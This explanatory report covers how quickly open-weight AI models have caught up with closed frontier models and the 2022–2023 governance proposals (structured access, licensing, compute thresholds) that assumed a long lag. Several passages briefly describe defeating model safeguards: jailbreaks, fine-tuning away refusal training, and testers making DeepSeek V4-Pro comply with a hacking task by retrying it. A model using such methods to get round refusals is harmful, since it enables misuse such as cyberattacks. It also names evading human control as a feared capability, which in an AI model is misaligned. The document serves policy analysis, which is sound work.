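# The lag between open-weight and frontier AI models, and the 2022–2023 governance proposals that relied on it

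## Open-weight models, closed models and what a lag is

Most of the leading American AI companies keep their large models on their own servers and let people use them through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which other companies' software can use to send requests to the model. These are called closed models. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, as files that anyone can download, run and alter. These are called open-weight models.

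In 2022 and 2023 closed models were well ahead, and a handful of companies had built them. Many proposals for governing AI therefore focused on placing duties or safeguards on those few companies. This report calls them developer-centred proposals. They generally assumed that everyone else, including publishers of open-weight models, would take a year or more to catch up. Since then open-weight models have mostly caught up in two to ten months, depending on the test. The shorter lag matters because a safeguard on the leading models protects people only until a comparable model without the safeguard is available.

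### Weights, training and running a model

A language model such as GPT or Claude consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. To produce text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and works out which word is likely to come next. It adds a word and repeats the calculation.

Training sets a model's weights, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares to numerical dials. An algorithm runs the model over vast amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with what comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training one of the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights and needs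 far less computation per request.

Most of the expense therefore goes into producing the weights, and someone who obtains a copy does not have to repeat it. They can also change the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples.

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 (*OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*). The software developer Simon Willison put K3's files at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on one consumer hard drive (Willison, 2026). But in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres.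 Hardly anyone will do that at home, but hosting firms will do it for paying customers. On 27 July, when the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

An open-weight release includes the model's weights but may leave the training data and development history secret. An open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made it, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much is enough. Most governance questions depend mainly on the weights, because anyone with the hardware can run and modify a model from its weights alone.

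The frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown at a given date, counting only publicly available models unless stated otherwise. Companies test new models internally before release, so the best model inside a laboratory is usually somewhat more capable than the best public one.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

In June 2020, OpenAI gave selected outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API and argued for keeping control of its models. It said that it could not easily predict how people would use them, and that an API "feels inherently safer" than an open-source release, because a developer cannot adjust access to a model after open-sourcing it. The announcement, whose text appears in Gilbane (2020), promised to cut off obviously harmful uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. Writers on AI governance use the term structured access for this arrangement,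 in which people use a model through a service the developer controls and do not hold the weights.

The developer has this control because every request passes through its servers. It can log requests, scan them for signs of misuse and close the account of someone who is writing malware. When users find a jailbreak, a form of words that gets round a model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and the fix reaches every user at once. It can also withdraw the model from some or all users. By one account, in DataNorth's *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2* (2026), American export rules forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to disable two of its newest models for foreign nationals on 12 June 2026. Such an order could not have disabled downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published four days later.

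Closed models can also be misused. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, notes that people jailbreak them and can get around some safeguards by fine-tuning a model through its API. The closed developer's advantage is that it can detect misuse and respond.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot see how people use it on their own machines. Monitoring, user bans and classifiers (separate programs that flag harmful requests) all require control over access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can remove. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that users could reverse such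 training with relative ease and at low cost (CNAS 2024). When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without fine-tuning by retrying the task a few times.

The developer also cannot take the files back. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the files can pass them on. The NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. CNAS called the release of weights "effectively irreversible", and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, treats this as a risk that existing governance frameworks cannot handle. A published model may fall out of use once better ones appear, but nobody can force this.

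The permanence of open weights is also part of their appeal. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it for years, because no provider can alter or retire it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

A developer that wants to publish weights and still limit misuse has to act before publication. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing cybersecurity material from its training. The company reported that the model scored 81% on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution (Mint, *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*, 2026). No outsider had confirmed those figures, and even if they are accurate, the model kept most of the capability.

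### The LLaMA leak

The first well-known demonstration of all this was accidental. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA. Researchers could apply for a copy of the weights, but Meta did not publish them for everyone or offer the model through an API. Vice described the eligible groups as approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

The restriction lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that a torrent of the model (a link for downloading it through BitTorrent) appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, and that the files then spread through several AI communities. Members of 4chan soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Vice called the leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak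 and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

Meta screened applicants, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. OpenAI's early users never received the weights and so could not leak them, but Meta gave the weights to the people it approved, and the restriction then depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

In June, senators on a subcommittee for technology and the law wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2023) listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the likely abuses. It asked how Meta had assessed the risk of release and how it was changing its policies in view of the model's "unrestrained availability". Six weeks later, Meta deliberately published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

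### Lag and score gap

How far open-weight models trail closed ones can be measured in time or in quality. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a level of capability to when an open-weight model does. The score gap is the difference, on a given date, between the best closed model's score and the best open-weight model's score on the same benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

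Suppose that one company sells access to a closed model called Alder and another publishes the weights of a model called Birch. Both bring out new versions from time to time, and these are their scores on the same test:

| Date | Alder (closed) | Birch (open-weight) | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year one | 50 | none yet | – | – |
| 1 July, year one | 56 | 50 | 6 months | 6 points |
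| 1 January, year two | 70 | 50 | no new Birch | 20 points |
| 1 April, year two | 82 | 70 | 3 months | 12 points |

In July of year one, Birch reaches a score of 50, six months after Alder did, and the newest Alder scores 56. The following April, Birch reaches 70, three months after Alder did, and the newest Alder scores 82. The lag has halved from six months to three, while the score gap has doubled from 6 points to 12.

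Both figures are correct. They differ because Alder improved faster in the second year. If the closed frontier rises at a steady *r* points a month and the lag is *L* months, the score gap is *r* × *L*. Alder gained one point a month in the first half of year one, so a six-month lag meant a 6-point gap. Early in year two it gained four points a month, so a three-month lag meant a 12-point gap. Conversely, when the frontier slows, the gap can narrow while the lag grows.

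Which figure to use depends on the question. A company choosing between Alder and Birch needs to know the gap, while a security team that wants to repair its systems before attackers can download a model as good as today's Alder needs to know the lag, because that is how long it has. The time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one is the preparation window, and the governance arguments mostly depend on it.

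Even in the invented example, the lag depends on the score at which it is measured. Alder scored 56 in July of year one, and no Birch reached 56 until the following April, so at that level the lag is nine months rather than three. An analyst who compares each new open-weight model with its nearest closed equivalent will tend to get a shorter lag than one who averages over every level in between. The lag also depends on the test used. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, for January to May 2026.

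### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It can be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in ninety days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on the developer, and both American and European rule-makers adopted one. Thresholds are practical because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and because a high enough threshold exempts everyone except the few companies that can afford such a run.

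Compute is a proxy for capability, though, and the relation between them shifts. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If so, a fixed compute threshold lets through a more capable model each year. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens the relation further because the second model's developer benefits from computation that somebody else paid for. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Chinese developers are often accused of relying on distillation.

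### The main releases, 2020 to 2026

| Model | Developer | First available | Weights open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 11 June 2020, by API to selected users | no |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | no |
| LLaMA | Meta | 24 February 2023, to approved applicants | 3 March 2023, by leak |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | no |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | same day |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | same day |
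| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | same day |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | same month |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | same month |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026, to subscribers | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |

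Most of the open-weight entries until late 2024 are Meta's models, and all the later ones come from Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models now, but, as Scientific American observes, they offer their most capable systems only through services they control.

Accounts of the same launch sometimes differ by a day. Fortune (2026) dates Moonshot AI's unveiling of K3 to 16 July, while Scientific American dates it to 17 July. For K3.1 Pro, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives 23 October and Mint gives 24 October. Time zones probably explain both differences.

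The interval between the last two columns matters more. Z.ai and Moonshot AI have begun selling models through their own services before releasing the weights, which followed three days later for GLM-5.2, eleven for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro. Until then the model is in practice closed, so the lag should be measured to the date the weights are released. Measuring to the launch date instead would shorten a four-month lag by up to a tenth.

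## The 2022–2023 case for regulating a few frontier developers

The case for developer-centred proposals appeared in pieces, in testimony to the US Senate, a company blog post and several research papers. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it.
2. Other developers reach the same capability later, as training becomes cheaper.
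3. The delay is long enough to test the leading models, write safety standards and prepare defences.
4. During the delay, the leading developers can keep the weights of dangerous models private.

If all of this holds, a government can limit the worst risks by supervising a handful of firms and leaving everyone else alone. It can identify those firms by their training costs, and the delay gives it time to respond. Keeping the weights private matters because the delay ends as soon as they are published or stolen.

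Proponents relied on some steps of the argument more than others. They agreed most about cost, and most did not estimate how long the delay would be.

### A small number of companies

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate subcommittee that would write to Meta about the LLaMA leak a month later. When Senator Cory Booker raised the concentration of the industry, Altman replied that the number of companies able to train true frontier models "is going to be small, just because of the resources required" (GeekWire, 2023). He concluded that OpenAI and its competitors needed intense scrutiny, and he asked the senators to protect start-ups that were building their own models.

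In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested that the government consider licences or registration for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He offered OpenAI's conduct as an example. The company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. It shared the weights of its strongest models only with Microsoft, and it monitored its API for misuse with automated filters and human reviewers. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI restricted access to the weights partly to protect its intellectual property, so it had commercial as well as safety reasons for doing so.

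Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and two other company leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority to oversee systems far more capable than any then in existence. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, it would inspect and audit projects. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could restrict how the project deployed its models. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find these projects.

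The post proposed exempting companies and open-source projects from licences and audits if their models stayed below a "significant capability threshold". It described the risks of current systems as in line with those of other internet technologies, and argued that heavy rules for existing systems would distract from the more capable ones above the threshold. An open project that crossed the threshold would have faced the same inspections as OpenAI, and the post did not suggest how an inspector could restrict a model after its weights were public.

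The same post says superintelligence would be hard to stop partly because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of groups trying is rising rapidly. This claim and Altman's answer to Booker can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the cost of training the best model in the world can rise while the cost of matching last year's best model falls.

### Why others would follow later

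In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyzed how falling costs affect who gets a capability and when. A developer that spends *i* dollars gets *h*(*i*) operations, a number that depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance *a*(*h*(*i*)), which depends on how good the training algorithms are. Performance means a direct measure, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Better chips raise *h* and better algorithms raise *a*, so the same money buys a better model each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this relation between money and performance compute efficiency.

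The cost of training a model to a given level of performance had been falling quickly. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000; by 2021 it cost $5. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

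An improvement of this kind has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the richest developers also move ahead. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues extended the idea to compute.

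They illustrate it with a Capability X and three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor has a more capable model. Dangerous capabilities should follow the same path, appearing first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spreading.

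Pilz and colleagues do not convert this into months, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose, as they do at first, that budgets stay constant and every developer benefits equally from each improvement. Suppose also that doubling efficiency helps a developer as much as doubling its budget. A developer that spends 1/*k* as much as the leader then matches the leader's current model once efficiency has risen *k*-fold. If efficiency doubles every *T* months, the lag is *T* × log₂ *k*.

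Two rates they cite give a value for *T*. The AI computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved every nine months. Together, these trends double efficiency about every six and a half months.

| Follower's budget as a share of the leader's | Lag |
|---|---|
| One half | about 6.5 months |
| One tenth | about 22 months |
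| One hundredth | about 43 months |

Image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models, although Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies a similar rate, a doubling roughly every seven months. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the lag depends heavily on the followers' budgets. A follower with a tenth of the leader's money trails by almost two years, and one with half trails by about six months. Anyone who expected a delay of years therefore assumed, among other things, that no well-funded developer would publish its weights.

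The lag could be longer or shorter than in the simple model. Two trends would lengthen it. Leaders were increasing their spending faster than anyone else, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. Leaders had also stopped sharing their methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. The lag would shrink where models approach a performance ceiling, as they did long ago in reading handwritten digits, because further spending gains the leader almost nothing while others keep catching up. It would vanish if a leader published its weights, as Meta had just done with Llama 2, or if a rival or a foreign state stole them.

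From this, Pilz and colleagues concluded that oversight of the largest investors would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They still thought other precautions were necessary, and much of their advice concerns how to use the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They recommended that leading developers test for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments could then tighten checks elsewhere, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that someone with a model's help still could not obtain a pathogen. Leading developers could also use their better models for defence, by finding and repairing software flaws before malicious users could exploit them with weaker models.

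They had doubts about the defensive plan because attack may be easier than defence in some fields. They gave biology as the most likely example, since even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for an agent that a weaker model had helped to design. They thought governments might have to restrict the spread of such capabilities. They were also sceptical that leading developers could gain much time by pausing together, since a pause works only while few others can train comparable models.

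### Keeping the weights private

The fullest statement of the fourth premise predates ChatGPT. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the arrangement OpenAI had adopted for GPT-3 and argued that other developers should treat it as the normal way to release potentially dangerous systems.

Shevlane starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and study and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the weights gives people both, while one that offers an API can let them use the tool in certain ways and keep the file.

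Structured access needs two sets of controls to work. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers or limiting how many requests each may send. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. An open-weight model trained to refuse harmful requests has use controls but no modification controls.

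Shevlane considered whether developers could instead publish some information and hold back the rest. Researchers at Microsoft had tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that it produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for the missing code had the whole chatbot, and those who didn't could not use it at all. Shevlane saw this as a general problem with technical know-how, because no amount of partial information lets people do only the beneficial things. Recipients may also pass the information on, as happened with the LLaMA leak a little over a year later.

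Shevlane also looked at ways to protect a model that runs on a user's own machine. Researchers had proposed encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, and training networks to be so sensitive to change that retraining ruins their performance. He thought such methods were worth developing for things like self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection, but he called control over local copies an uphill struggle and judged cloud services much better suited to the purpose.

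His account of OpenAI's rules in early 2022 shows how flexible a cloud service can be and how much depends on the company running it. OpenAI generally allowed some uses of GPT-3, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots, but released one itself before the end of that year.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies, which may make bad or commercially convenient decisions. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that companies would not decide alone. He also argued that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say in how others use it, because no community can collectively set limits once the weights are public. And he doubted that wide availability helps the weak most, since free software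 for monitoring staff is of little use to an employee when only the employer is in a position to use it. His first answer depended on regulators that did not yet exist, so the objection still applied in the meantime.

No interface can stop another company from training an equivalent model and publishing its weights, and Shevlane did not estimate how long that would take.

### The proposal for licences

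In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 co-authors turned the case into a regulatory scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. It uses "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. The group did not think any existing model had reached this point, but thought the next generation might.

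"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that three problems make frontier models hard to regulate. The unexpected capabilities problem is that a model can acquire an ability suddenly as its developer scales up training, and nobody can test for everything. Users may also find new abilities after release, as they did when they discovered that language models solve more problems if asked to reason step by step. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, because users find ways around its refusals and because the same skill, such as persuasive writing, can serve good or bad ends. The proliferation problem is that models spread to people who could not have afforded the tens of millions of dollars it cost to train them.

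The three problems make each other worse. A developer might publish a model's weights before anyone had discovered what it could do. For this reason Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to intervene during development, before a model reached the public. Their scheme had three building blocks:

- **Safety standards.** Governments, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write them together and update them often.
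- **Visibility for regulators.** Companies would disclose information about their models, auditors would check it, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** The options ran from voluntary certification through fines by a supervisory authority to a licence.

A licence could apply when a company released a model, as medicines need approval before sale, or before it trained one. Licences for development are less common, but *Frontier AI Regulation* pointed to experimental aircraft and to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The paper favoured covering development because thieves might steal a model before its release and because companies use new models internally first. It considered licences justified only for the highest-risk work, and warned that imposing them on the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that licensing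 could concentrate the industry and that large companies might capture the regulator. The licence did not become law in the form the paper described, but governments took up the idea of a compute threshold.

The standards would tie each model's release to its assessed risk. A company could freely release a model with no serious risks, but could not release one with severe risks that no safeguard could contain. If a model was dangerous in some uses and safe in others, the company could offer it with identity checks and close monitoring. If a model's risks remained uncertain, the proposal was to limit who could receive the weights and watch for new evidence for a period of, say, twelve months. The model could then count as safe if nothing alarming emerged.

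To decide which developers the rules should cover, they suggested that the rules could exempt any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount they estimated would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. Because better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, they suggested lowering it over time according to a formula. Someone could also download an open-weight model trained below the threshold and continue training it until it passed the threshold. To address this, they suggested some minimal requirements on publishing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

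### How fast models had already spread

Anderljung and colleagues listed five examples of capabilities spreading after their first appearance:

| First model | What followed | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia), which generates realistic faces | Nvidia published the model itself | immediate |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts the shapes of proteins | A group of researchers built and published OpenFold | about 2 years |
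| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | DeepMind built Gopher | about 7 months |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Users posted the leaked weights | about 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Stanford researchers built Alpaca | about 3 months |

The times measure different events. Nvidia's and Meta's models spread because copies of the originals became available, so nobody had to reproduce them. OpenFold was a reproduction by people outside the company, and it took two years. Gopher came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and its seven months run to December 2020, when DeepMind had the model internally. DeepMind announced it a year later, so the two public announcements were 19 months apart.

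Alpaca is the weakest case. The Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA on example answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Alpaca's answers resembled ChatGPT's, but the paper notes later research finding that this method fails to match the larger model's capabilities. The three months are how long it took to produce a cheap imitation, and are weak evidence of when an open model would equal ChatGPT. Alpaca was still a warning, because it showed that outsiders could use a closed model's answers to improve an open one.

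Anderljung and colleagues presented the list as evidence that capabilities spread, but cautioned that the cases were not necessarily typical. They estimated more generally that, for models offered only through an API, other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. They defined reproduction as any other developer reaching at least the same performance, so a rival that kept its own weights private would count. The estimate therefore implies that open-weight models lagged by at least a year or so, leaving aside leaks and companies that publish their own best models. Elsewhere they wrote more loosely of reproduction within several years.

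"Frontier AI Regulation" names proliferation as one of its three core problems and calls for oversight before release because it expects models to spread soon afterwards, so it does not treat the lag as making regulation easy. Its proposals do rely on training being expensive, which it acknowledges in a list of uncertainties. If millions of people could one day afford to build dangerous models, it says, regulators might do better to control how people use the models and to protect society against the harm. It also compares withholding weights to the way security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has repaired it. The analogy implies a temporary delay, with publication once the danger has passed.

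### The expected delay

The longest estimate from 2023 came from a debate about China. Opponents of regulation said it would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them, and Altman himself had mentioned this danger at the Senate hearing. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that China was "years, not months" behind, too far for this to be a reason not to regulate. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years.

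As evidence, they cited WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It made headlines for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the figure came from adding up several models that worked together. Baidu, the Chinese search company, used only prerecorded demonstrations when it launched its competitor to ChatGPT, and early users found that the chatbot struggled with simple arithmetic. Chinese developers also depended on foreign chips and research. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. Much Chinese progress came from reproducing research published abroad, which they likened to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Censorship rules made development harder, because developers had to stop their chatbots from discussing forbidden topics without making them useless.

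These were good reasons to think that Chinese companies were behind in June 2023, but weaker grounds for predicting how long the lag would last. A follower can stay close with less effort than the leader, and the article's estimate of the lag rested on conversations with researchers. Toner and colleagues also compared two countries and made no claim about open-weight models, the best-known of which came that year from Meta, an American company. Their estimate became relevant to the open–closed lag only when Chinese companies became the main publishers of strong open-weight models.

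| Source | Whose delay | Length stated |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane, January 2022 | none discussed | none |
| Altman at the Senate, May 2023 | companies outside the few that can afford frontier training | none |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | none; number of developers "rapidly increasing" | none |
| Toner and colleagues, June 2023 | Chinese language models behind American ones | at least 2 or 3 years |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | any developer reproducing a model offered by API | 1 to 2 years |
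| Pilz and colleagues, November 2023 | smaller investors behind large ones | none; a "critical period" |

Only Toner and colleagues claimed that a lag would last several years, and they were writing about China. Anderljung and colleagues expected one to two years. Altman, OpenAI, Shevlane, and Pilz and colleagues gave no length, though their proposals would work better with a longer lag. Other writers in 2023 thought capabilities would spread faster than any of these estimates implied.

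Whether one to two years would be enough depends on what a government or company meant to do with the time. Some of the work could happen before the lag began. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so the testing took no time away from defenders, and it would have helped them if the company had shared what it learned. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to require such sharing. Other tasks could start only after release or needed new institutions. Anderljung and colleagues warned that setting up an effective regulatory regime is slow while AI develops quickly, and the twelve months of monitoring they suggested for uncertain models would use up most or all of a one-year lag. With the lag of "only a few months" that Özcan and colleagues describe, a comparable open-weight model would be available long before the monitoring ended.

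## The 2022–2023 case that capabilities would spread quickly

Opponents of developer-centred proposals accepted that training a frontier model was expensive, but argued that only one company had to pay for it. Once someone published a capable model, anyone else could improve it for a few hundred dollars, and thousands of people would be trying ideas at once. Secrets would also spread quickly, because researchers publish papers and change employers. If this was right, licensing the biggest developers would do little to stop their models' capabilities from spreading, and would mostly burden anyone trying to compete with them. Limits on publishing weights would deprive academics, start-ups and outside critics of the models they worked with.

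The best-known forecast of this kind came from inside one of the companies that licences would have covered.

### The Google memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat". A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Someone shared the text anonymously on a public Discord server. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) republished it for their firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, saying they had verified it and disagreed with it. The next day, *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) named Sernau as the writer.

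Sernau's evidence was what hobbyists and university groups had done in the six weeks after the LLaMA leak:

| Date in 2023 | Project | Result, as Sernau described it | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Artem Andreenko | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though too slowly to be useful | – |
| 13 March | Alpaca and alpaca-lora | LLaMA learns to follow instructions, within hours on one consumer graphics card | – |
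| 18 March | Georgi Gerganov | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook | – |
| 19 March | Vicuna | "Parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge | $300 |
| 3 April | Koala | People prefer it to ChatGPT, or have no preference, more than half the time | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | 48.3% of human preferences, against 51.7% for ChatGPT | – |

Much of this depended on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number. LoRA leaves a grid *W* unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin grids, so the result is *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 256 times fewer. Sernau wrote that the reduction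 could be up to several thousand times. He pointed out that such updates cost about $100, that people could stack them, and that they could share an update without sharing Meta's weights.

From this he predicted that small models, which people could improve every day, would overtake giant ones that took months to retrain. He expected that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its policy. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models. He also argued that a company's control over how people use its models "is a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose can use a free model instead.

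Sernau was right that open models would stay close to closed ones, but three years later they still trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. He was wrong about size, since Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, is about 200 times larger than his examples, which had about 13 billion parameters. Customers also kept paying for closed models. The Japanese column *GoogleはAI競争に負けたのか* (一色, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google's Gemini models were earning $12 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026.

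The same column reports that SemiAnalysis no longer counted Google DeepMind among the frontier laboratories in August 2026. Sernau had feared a similar decline, but he had wanted Google to put less into giant models, whereas SemiAnalysis blamed a cautious bureaucracy and years of timidity in allocating computing power. His point about prices may hold up better. According to the column, the publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that if open-weight models keep pushing down the price of running AI, having the best model could become strategically vital and still make little money.

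### What cheap fine-tuning copied

Later in May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested the claim that small fine-tuned models already matched ChatGPT. Seven of the eight researchers had built Koala, one of Sernau's main examples.

The researchers started with three base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not as assistants: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They fine-tuned these on ChatGPT's answers, using between 300,000 and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the answers came from conversations that users had posted online, so the group did not have to query OpenAI's service. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70%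 of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving gave a different result. Training on the conversations did not improve the models on any of them, and sometimes made them worse. One test, Natural Questions, asks for facts found in Wikipedia. For this test the group also trained versions on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions:

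| Base model | No imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

Training on general conversations lowered the larger model's original score by 5 points, while training on a narrow task raised that original score by 7 points, closing most of the 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Imitation could therefore transfer a particular skill, but not ChatGPT's abilities as a whole.

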